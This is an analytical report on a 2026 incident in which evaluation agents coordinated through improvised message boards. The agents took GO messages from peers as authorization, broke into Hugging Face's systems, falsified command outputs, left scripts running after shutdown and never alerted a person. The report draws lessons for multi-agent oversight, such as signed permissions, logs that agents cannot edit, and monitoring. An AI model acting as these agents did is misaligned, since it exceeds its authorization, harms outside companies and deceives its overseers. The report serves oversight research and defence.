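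Some agents followed rules even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. One saw that many others were violating a hold and decided to keep to it anyway. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a complaint that another agent "ignored our pause requests" and was blocking a queue. Simon points out that nobody has yet systematically studied how the agents responded to violations. Such a study would show whether they enforced their norms or only announced them.

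The rules worked well in a case that Wijk and colleagues describe. A small team of agents had put a modified file in a shared store, hoping it would help them cheat. Only the file's owner was supposed to change it, but the file disappeared and the owner did not respond. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated, unsure whether breaking the ownership rule was worse than leaving the file missing. It remembered that another member had once waited a set time before stepping in, so it announced a countdown. Nobody objected, and it uploaded the copy. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and promised to leave the file alone.

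To cheat on a test, the team had in effect turned a precedent into a succession rule for the file's ownership. The rule included a waiting period, a public notice and a chance to object. The returning owner accepted the result, so the file did not end up with two owners. Engineers who design such rules in advance aim for much the same thing.

Another agent used the same kind of notice badly. It proposed a riskier action, said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, and proceeded when no veto came within about 40 seconds. If the one agent with a good reason to object had checked the board every ten minutes, it would have had about a 7% chance of looking during that time. The agent's rule treated silence as agreement, a mistake Turner and Killian described in crowds.

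A veto did stop one improper act. An agent had gained access to somebody's email account on a machine the group had broken into. It considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would deceive a real person, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first one obeyed. The objector appears to be the same agent that had found leaked passwords for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, which the group was about to attack. The group had a limit, as emergent norm theory predicts, but it was an odd one, because the group ruled out a deceptive email to a company's customer while accepting a break-in to the company's servers.

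### Approval from other agents

Agents also began to treat each other's approval as permission. OpenAI describes one that held off running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because its user had asked it to attack only the test program. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent reasoned that "GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead. The second agent could decide the timing, but it had no more right than the first to authorize an attack on Hugging Face.

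An agent could reach the same result without any message. One agent that had obtained access to a cloud computing service noted that there were no holds on the service and that the board did not prohibit using it, and concluded that it was free to look around. By then it was checking the group's rules instead of its principal's. Even one of the investigators' AI assistants did something similar. When Wijk and colleagues asked why an earlier analysis had not plainly called an act of deception malicious, the assistant suggested that the agent responsible had the board's approval.

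Late in the incident, some agents began signing their messages after one had accidentally impersonated another. Nineteen agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A GO message did not give permission to act, even when it was signed, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The group also asked its members to give up their own chances of success. Some experiments were likely to crash the run of any agent that tried them, so coordinators sent recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that the results would help hundreds. The reluctant agent reasoned that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go on. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

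An agent with a very large budget gave in to similar pressure, but not every agent did. The agent that invented one of these experiments removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer because the risk was too high.

The volunteers' reasoning depended on the false belief about the scorer. An agent that had seen its flag too early believed it was "poisoned" and could no longer pass, so it seemed to have almost nothing to lose by making a sacrifice. In fact, it could have submitted the flag and passed.

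### Who joined the attack

On July 11 one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed that it worked. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and about 700 eventually took part. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours and were still active, more than 90% joined quickly.

That figure is weak evidence of how a randomly chosen agent would behave. The 533 had found the board, stayed on it and spent hours helping others cheat, so agents that objected may already have left. OpenAI reports that some did leave, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

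AI assistants sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
| :- | :- |
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared access or passwords | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
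| To reset the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, only a minority of agents joined because coordinators ordered them to. Most seem to have joined because they thought the attack might help with a shared problem. This fits Turner and Killian's view that members of a crowd have different motives better than it fits the idea of soldiers following a commander.

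The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that its user had authorized only the test server. Another acknowledged this but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical doubts sometimes made an agent more careful. One avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen access. None alerted a person. These agents knew the relevant rule but let the group's behavior outweigh it, so better knowledge of the rules would not have helped them.

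### After the coordinators stopped

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended their runs. All eleven agents that the AI assistants had rated as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. Activity on the board dropped sharply.

The record doesn't establish whether the group collapsed because it lost its coordinators. Many ordinary members stopped at the same time, which would have reduced the number of messages anyway. The attack had also produced little that was useful for deceiving the scorer, and the founder's successor had apparently lost interest. On July 13 Hugging Face shut out the remaining members.

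Later events suggest that the group could replace its leaders. On July 13, another agent was coordinating work on OpenAI's own systems, and the agents obtained administrator access to the software store that hosted their message board. By July 19, according to OpenAI, agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters. A later wave of agents also found the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. Removing the leaders of an unauthorized group may therefore not be enough if its members, communication channel and reasons for acting remain.

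### Where the habit may have come from

OpenAI traces the message boards to training. It trains its models to divide work and exchange information through an official tool for teams of agents. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool left notes in shared storage, often for their own later use. Other agents found the notes and realized other agents were present. Cooperating sometimes helped them succeed, and training rewarded that success, which reinforced the cooperation. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

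Events after an outage give this explanation some support. OpenAI rebuilt its software store on July 6, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted the tests the next day, and by July 8 new agents had created new boards, although they could not have read the old messages. The new agents must have brought the tendency with them or developed it again in the same circumstances, rather than learned it from the old board.

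OpenAI's explanation still relies on a review of old training records. A stronger test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the team tool and one without, and give both the same impossible tasks. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. Those companies may train for teamwork too, but the reports make it less likely that the cause is specific to OpenAI.

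Training for teamwork may also explain why agents obeyed GO. A good worker agent accepts assignments from other agents, and these agents did even when the sender had no authority under OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI now says its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with, and it is training models to distrust unauthorized instructions. If that training goes too far, workers may refuse a legitimate new leader after a crash.

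Ordinary teams may be less prone to this behavior than the test suggests. When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. The agents in July had huge budgets, tasks they could not complete and fewer safeguards.

### Two rules from Hurricane Katrina

People also make harmful rules under pressure, sometimes with good intentions. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, doctors at Memorial Medical Center had to decide which patients to evacuate first. The journalist Sheri Fink reconstructed their decisions in *The Deadly Choices at Memorial* (2009). The doctors agreed that newborns in intensive care and some critically ill adults should go early. One of them then suggested that patients with do-not-resuscitate orders should go last,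 though this was not in the hospital's disaster plans.

Under a do-not-resuscitate order, staff should not try to revive a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped, but the patient may not be dying or willing to wait for rescue. The doctor who made the suggestion later told Fink he had believed that these patients had terminal or irreversible conditions and therefore had the least to lose. Staff later sorted the remaining patients into three groups and put those with do-not-resuscitate orders in the last group, along with the sickest.

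Rescuers recovered 45 bodies from the hospital. Nobody can say how many of them would have lived under a different rule, because the heat, the power loss and the slow rescue were also dangerous. Louisiana investigated whether staff had hastened some deaths with drugs, and a grand jury declined to indict the doctor at the center of the case.

Unlike the agents, the doctors had real authority, since somebody at the hospital had to decide the order of evacuation. Their mistake was to take what patients or their families had agreed to for one purpose and use it to decide something else. Anthropic's rule that agents cannot expand an approval by relaying it is meant to prevent the same error.

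The second rule concerned the Crescent City Connection, a bridge from New Orleans to the suburbs across the Mississippi. New Orleans officials told people to walk over it to safety. The King's Fund's *Discipline and agility in a crisis* recounts how another police force then stopped them at gunpoint. The officers came mainly from the suburb of Gretna, and most of the people they turned back were Black. Gretna's officials said the town had no food or shelter to offer and that they feared disorder.

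The officers on the bridge coordinated well with each other, as did the officials who sent people toward it, but the two groups gave opposite orders. The case also shows that a rule can do harm even if it only forbids things. A group that tells its own members to wait may lose some time, but the officers' rule kept other people in a flooded city.

### Coordination, belief and authority

Simon separates three questions about a group of agents: whether it coordinates well, whether the beliefs that guide it are accurate, and whether its actions stay within what somebody authorized. A group of agents, like a group of people, can do well on one and badly on the others.

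| Case | Coordination | Main belief | Authority |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Effective, despite clashes | False: the scorer did not inspect transcripts | None, as many agents recognized |
| Evacuation order at Memorial | Good among the doctors | False: a do-not-resuscitate order does not mean a patient is dying | Real, but stretched |
| Closing the bridge | Good on each side, bad between them | Partly true: supplies were short, but rumors exaggerated the violence | Disputed |
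| Boat evacuation on September 11 | Good | True: people needed to leave | Mostly real, though Day sometimes acted first |

Better coordination did not correct the agents' false belief. Simon points out that when they confirmed it to each other, they were mostly repeating what they had read in the same paper, so their agreement grew without any new evidence. The belief was also hard to test. The obvious test was to submit a flag and see what happened, but an agent's run ended when it submitted, so it could not tell the others the result. Some of their experiments revealed a little about how the scorer worked, but none showed whether it read transcripts.

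If someone at OpenAI had told the agents the truth on the first evening, the agents would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face, and most of the damage might never have happened. But they could still have submitted flags they had obtained by cheating. Accurate information would have reduced the harm without making their conduct authorized. Authorized agents can also act on wrong information. The hospital orchestrator had full authority to move appointments, but it moved every one an hour early because it was wrong about the time zone.

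This suggests that the hospital's six workers can freely make conventions, such as a standard way to label finished batches. They can also briefly restrict themselves, for example by asking each other not to touch a clinic's records during a check. Such a hold should expire automatically, so that a crashed worker doesn't block the others forever, and it should not apply to anyone outside the team. If the worker responsible for a batch stops responding, the others can announce a countdown and then take over the batch, because all six already have permission to copy records.

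The workers may not make their own rule that they will open the new booking system if the duty manager doesn't object within ten minutes. The hospital's fallback also has them act when a person says nothing, since they reopen the old system if nobody answers within 30 minutes. But the hospital wrote that fallback itself and decided what its silence would mean before the move began.

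## How people can keep oversight while a team reorganizes

The hospital's duty manager may be asleep when the orchestrator crashes and not log in until an hour later. By then another worker is assigning the batches, two workers have agreed to leave one clinic's records alone, and the whole team is labelling finished work in a new way. These changes may all be within the rules, but the manager still needs to find out which worker is coordinating, judge whether the work is sound, and stop or correct it if it is not.

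### Bringing improvised groups back under direction

Emergency managers have a similar problem when they reach a disaster and find that residents have already organized themselves. Twigg and Mosel point out that outsiders often struggle to identify the right person to speak to in such a group. Managers therefore start by finding a contact. Many American emergency plans also provide for a volunteer reception center, where staff register people who turn up, brief them and match them with jobs. An international standard, ISO 22319, has offered planners guidelines on spontaneous volunteers since 2017.

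| Step | With volunteers | With agents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Liaison | The group chooses someone to deal with officials | One agent answers questions for the team, but people can still question the others |
| Registration | Staff record names, skills and contact details | Software lists every running agent, its owner and its permissions |
| Briefing | Volunteers learn the hazards, the plan and who is in charge | Each agent gets current instructions from a principal, not from another agent's notes |
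| Limited task | Volunteers fill sandbags or hand out water | An agent copies one clinic's records |
| Handover | Volunteers explain what they have done and pass the job to a professional crew | The agent writes a checkpoint and loses its permissions |

Officials can direct improvised groups without breaking them up, though the evidence for this comes mostly from single cases. After a gasoline explosion in Guadalajara, Mexico, in 1992, official agencies lent equipment to informal groups and organized some citizens into "semi-formal" groups. After the 2003 earthquake in Bam, Iran, volunteers learned to recognize neighbors who needed psychological support and refer them to professionals. Nobody compared these groups with similar ones that officials had left alone, so we don't know how much better they did as a result.

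In a survey in Sri Lanka after the 2004 tsunami, local people were generally dissatisfied with how outside agencies had used their skills. In China in 2008, some local governments would not let volunteer groups into disaster sites or share information with them. Twigg and Mosel also report that volunteers who wait too long for decisions become impatient and are more likely to act on their own and break rules, so a slow approval process can cause the behavior it is meant to prevent.

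People have more power over agents than over volunteers, since they can list every agent and shut any of them down. But the list has to come from the software that starts the agents. Simon notes that the agents on the programming wiki named themselves, so counting the names doesn't show how many agents took part. Agents don't get impatient the way people do, but they probably shouldn't have to wait long for an answer either, since the warehouse agent took over a colleague's work when it had none of its own.

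### Why agents did not alert anyone

A manager who arrives late depends on somebody in the group to report what has gone wrong. In the July 2026 incident, no agent is known to have done this. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to warn a person, or considered it, about the cheating or the attack. The search returned ten results, of which they counted between three and six as real examples. In all of these, the agent briefly considered alerting someone but didn't.

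An AI assistant that analyzed these examples gave three main reasons why agents did not report problems to a person. Some agents thought reporting was not their task. One found exposed credentials, considered reporting them, and decided that this was outside its job. Others saw no easy way to reach a person. An agent that recognized a serious security breach reasoned, "We can notify? No user." None of the agents looked for a way to report. Finally, some took their concerns to the message board, as if the group were a suitable authority. One found a private key in some logs and asked the board to contain the problem urgently, although another agent had probably caused it.

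The search may have missed cases, but even if it missed nine out of ten, only about 60 agents, or less than 5%, would have thought of telling a person. The three reasons are less certain because they come from an AI's reading of a handful of transcripts.

The agents were also taking a test with no user present, which is an unusual position. The result does not show what they would have done with an obvious way to report. The o3 agents in Bai and colleagues' simulated hospital often called a human, but they did so to get help with their own task rather than to report what other agents were doing.

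### A route around the orchestrator

Developers could give every worker a tool that messages a person directly. The worker's instructions would need to make reporting part of its task and explain that only a principal's answer settles the matter. This would address all three reasons the agents did not report.

A direct route from worker agents to a person is most useful in a silent failure, because otherwise complaints about the orchestrator's work go to the orchestrator. Suppose one of the hospital's worker agents notices that appointments are ending up an hour early in the new system. It could send the duty manager one record from the old system and its copy from the new one, and explain what it will do if nobody answers. The manager could check that report in a minute.

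The tool helps only if a worker notices the mistake. It also lets a faulty or compromised worker falsely accuse a good orchestrator, so a report should lead to a check rather than automatic replacement.

A report can also reach someone who does not act on it. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the security incident of July 5 did not know the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes another missed warning, from a monitoring tool on June 27, the day after agents first obtained administrator access to OpenAI's software store. Reports need to reach someone who can stop the work and see earlier reports about the same agents.

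### Keeping authority with the principals

When a new agent takes over coordination, every permission should still come from a principal. To ensure this, the principal can use a secret key to sign a short list of what the team may do. The booking systems then check the signature before accepting a change.

The signatures that agents invented in July could not provide this protection. They showed that two messages came from the same agent, but Wijk and colleagues explain that nothing backed up that agent's original claim about who it was. A principal's key would back up that claim.

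This protection fails if agents get hold of the key. On July 13, agents obtained the signing key of OpenAI's software store and used it to forge administrator credentials. The hospital should therefore keep its key on a machine that the workers cannot reach, and be able to cancel the key quickly.

Oversight can also fail if the principal approves something without knowing enough. After rebuilding the software store in July, OpenAI approved resuming its cybersecurity tests before it understood what the message board meant, so its approval did not make the tests safe.

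### A record that agents cannot edit

Each change in a team's structure needs an entry that says who is coordinating, why and until when. After the hospital's election, it might read as follows:

*02:14. Worker 3 replaces the orchestrator after three missed signals. It may assign batches and renew permission to copy. It may not delete records. Ends 03:14.*

Software outside the team should write the entry and send it to the duty manager and the supplier. Then the manager won't waste time questioning a crashed orchestrator, and the supplier won't send it instructions.

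The behavior of the agents in July is a good reason not to let a team keep its own record. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the account of what they had done. About 7% made a command's output look different from what it really was. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of this technique and no agent that had changed earlier entries in the transcripts.

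OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' finding of false outputs in the transcripts they received, unless the two are describing different logs. Even if a log is out of the agents' reach, it will record false reports if an agent has interfered with the program that reports to it. The hospital should therefore compare the workers' log with counts taken by the booking systems themselves.

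A record can also be too long to use. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days to analyze a board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Their AI assistants wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only partly check. A duty manager at two in the morning needs a one-line summary of each change, with the details available separately.

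### New rules that expire

Agents can make rules faster than people can review them. People could require a team to enter each new rule in the record with its purpose, the agents it applies to and an end time. The rule would lapse at that time unless a person approved it, and the agents could not renew it themselves. A rule that permitted something new would not take effect until a person approved it.

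| New rule in the hospital | Before approval | If nobody approves it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A standard label for finished batches | Applies for a day | Workers return to the old label |
| A hold on one clinic's records | Applies for ten minutes | The hold ends |
| Permission to correct patients' telephone numbers | Does not apply | Nothing changes |

This is meant to stop an unsanctioned norm from becoming established simply because nobody objected.

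The message board shows how hard it is to choose one time limit for everything. After an agent set up a mailbox on July 10, about five hours passed before a colleague left a message in it, and about eight before the idea clearly spread to an agent outside the pair. Signed messages caught on much faster, and agents were checking each other's signatures within about an hour. A four-hour limit would have ended the mailbox before anyone else used it but given signatures plenty of time to spread. It makes more sense to base the limit on the harm a rule could do.

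Expiry works only for rules that agents write down. The record shows no rule posted on the board telling agents to join an attack if others were joining, yet at least one agent continued partly because its peers were taking part. To find a norm like that, people have to look at what agents do and how they explain it. Approval could also become automatic. A manager who receives forty harmless rules about labels may approve the next one without reading it.

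### Stopping the whole group

Removing a team's leaders may not stop it, so people need a way to stop every member at once. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is also designed so that the models stop if it goes down. In 35 seconds at full speed, the hospital's six workers could copy 525 more records, which someone could check and undo fairly easily.

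Stopping a model does not necessarily stop the programs it has started. Some of the July agents left scripts that sent information to the message board after the agents had shut down. Others had worked from a computer that a customer of the cloud company Modal was renting, and Hugging Face had to ask Modal to lock them out. To stop agents completely, people therefore have to end any remaining programs, cancel the agents' credentials and warn outside companies whose systems the agents may still be using.

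Halting all the agents when the control system fails makes sense in research, where a pause mostly delays the work. In a hospital or a fleet of driverless taxis, halting could cause problems like those Waymo had in San Francisco, so the system should bring the agents to a safe state instead.

### When everyone needs an answer at once

All these measures create work for people, and a reorganization creates much of it at once. OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts is that staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

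Suppose 20 alerts arrive together, four people are on duty and each alert takes ten minutes to check. In half an hour they can clear at most 12, so they would pause the work behind the other eight. A staff shortage would therefore interrupt more work rather than leave more agents unsupervised. A research laboratory should prefer that outcome, but the four people would be under pressure to clear alerts quickly.

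Frequent false alarms add to that pressure. If a monitor checks 50,000 runs a day and wrongly flags 0.2% of them, it produces about 100 false alerts. If there were also two real alerts, someone who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 98% of the time.

Combining similar reports makes oversight easier. If all six of the hospital's workers lose contact with the orchestrator, the duty manager should get one message with a count of six. But the program that combines the reports must not hide a seventh report about something different, such as a warning about the disks. People could use AI to sort the reports, preferably a different model from the team's. However, the AI may miss things. One of Wijk and colleagues' assistants overlooked a large amount of data, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

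### OpenAI's other changes

OpenAI's main remedy is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which AI systems check its models' written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. The company already monitored many training runs this way, but not the evaluations involved in the incident. After the incident, it required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by reward). By November 18, monitoring covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

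Finding and judging a problem now takes longer than shutting the models down. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to decide whether it is a false alarm. An hour can therefore pass before anyone uses the 35-second stop. On July 11, agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face and posted the company's stolen credentials on their board 29 minutes later.

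OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. They may do less well in future incidents, because the company used hindsight to get better at spotting this kind of behavior. The method also depends on models continuing to reason openly. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that agents had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer, but one agent's reasoning included speculation about whether its thoughts were being logged.

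The company is also working on tools that would end an evaluation if the staff on call don't respond quickly. It is clarifying who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it, and it plans to make unauthorized coordination between agents a trigger for escalation. In training, it is rewarding models that recognize a broken task and ask for clarification or stop safely. This addresses the impossible tasks that started much of the trouble in July.

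OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Most of the evidence that these changes work comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with the company excluded its safeguards and its planned remedies.

### What outside investigators need

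Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the incident, METR set out what a full outside investigation would require. The proposal, summarized in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, was partly a response to 44 earlier cases in which agents from several companies had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The investigation that followed met only some of METR's requirements.

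| What METR asked for | What Wijk and colleagues had |
| :- | :- |
| The ability to run every model involved | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was outside the agreed scope |
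| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI |

Wijk and colleagues first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators could not tell from them how sophisticated the coordination was, and they did not learn that agents had falsified command outputs until they received a larger set. If the inquiry had ended after the first visit, it would have missed this, one of its most important findings.

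OpenAI has since made outside access more regular. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The four organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Public officials can seek information without such agreements. CyberScoop reported in August that 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records it would not have offered, though officials may need technical help to understand them.

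### Law and official guidance

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its results, and halt it "in a safe state". They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A separate article requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

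These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by existing safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on August 2, 2028.

Article 14 supports several of the measures above, especially the stop and the requirement that people can understand what they are overseeing. But it does not specify what should happen when one agent takes over from another, or who oversees a team whose agents belong to several companies. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 probably would not have covered the evaluation in July.

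Official guidance on agents is more specific but usually voluntary. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises organizations to limit in advance which tools and systems an agent can use, and to decide when a person must approve its actions. It also warns that people may trust an agent too readily once it has worked well for a while.

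The hospital's booking migration probably would not count as high-risk under the EU's rules, because moving appointments between two systems does not determine who receives care. The hospital would therefore have to write these protections into its contract with the supplier, including by naming who receives the workers' reports at night and who may restart the team after a stop.
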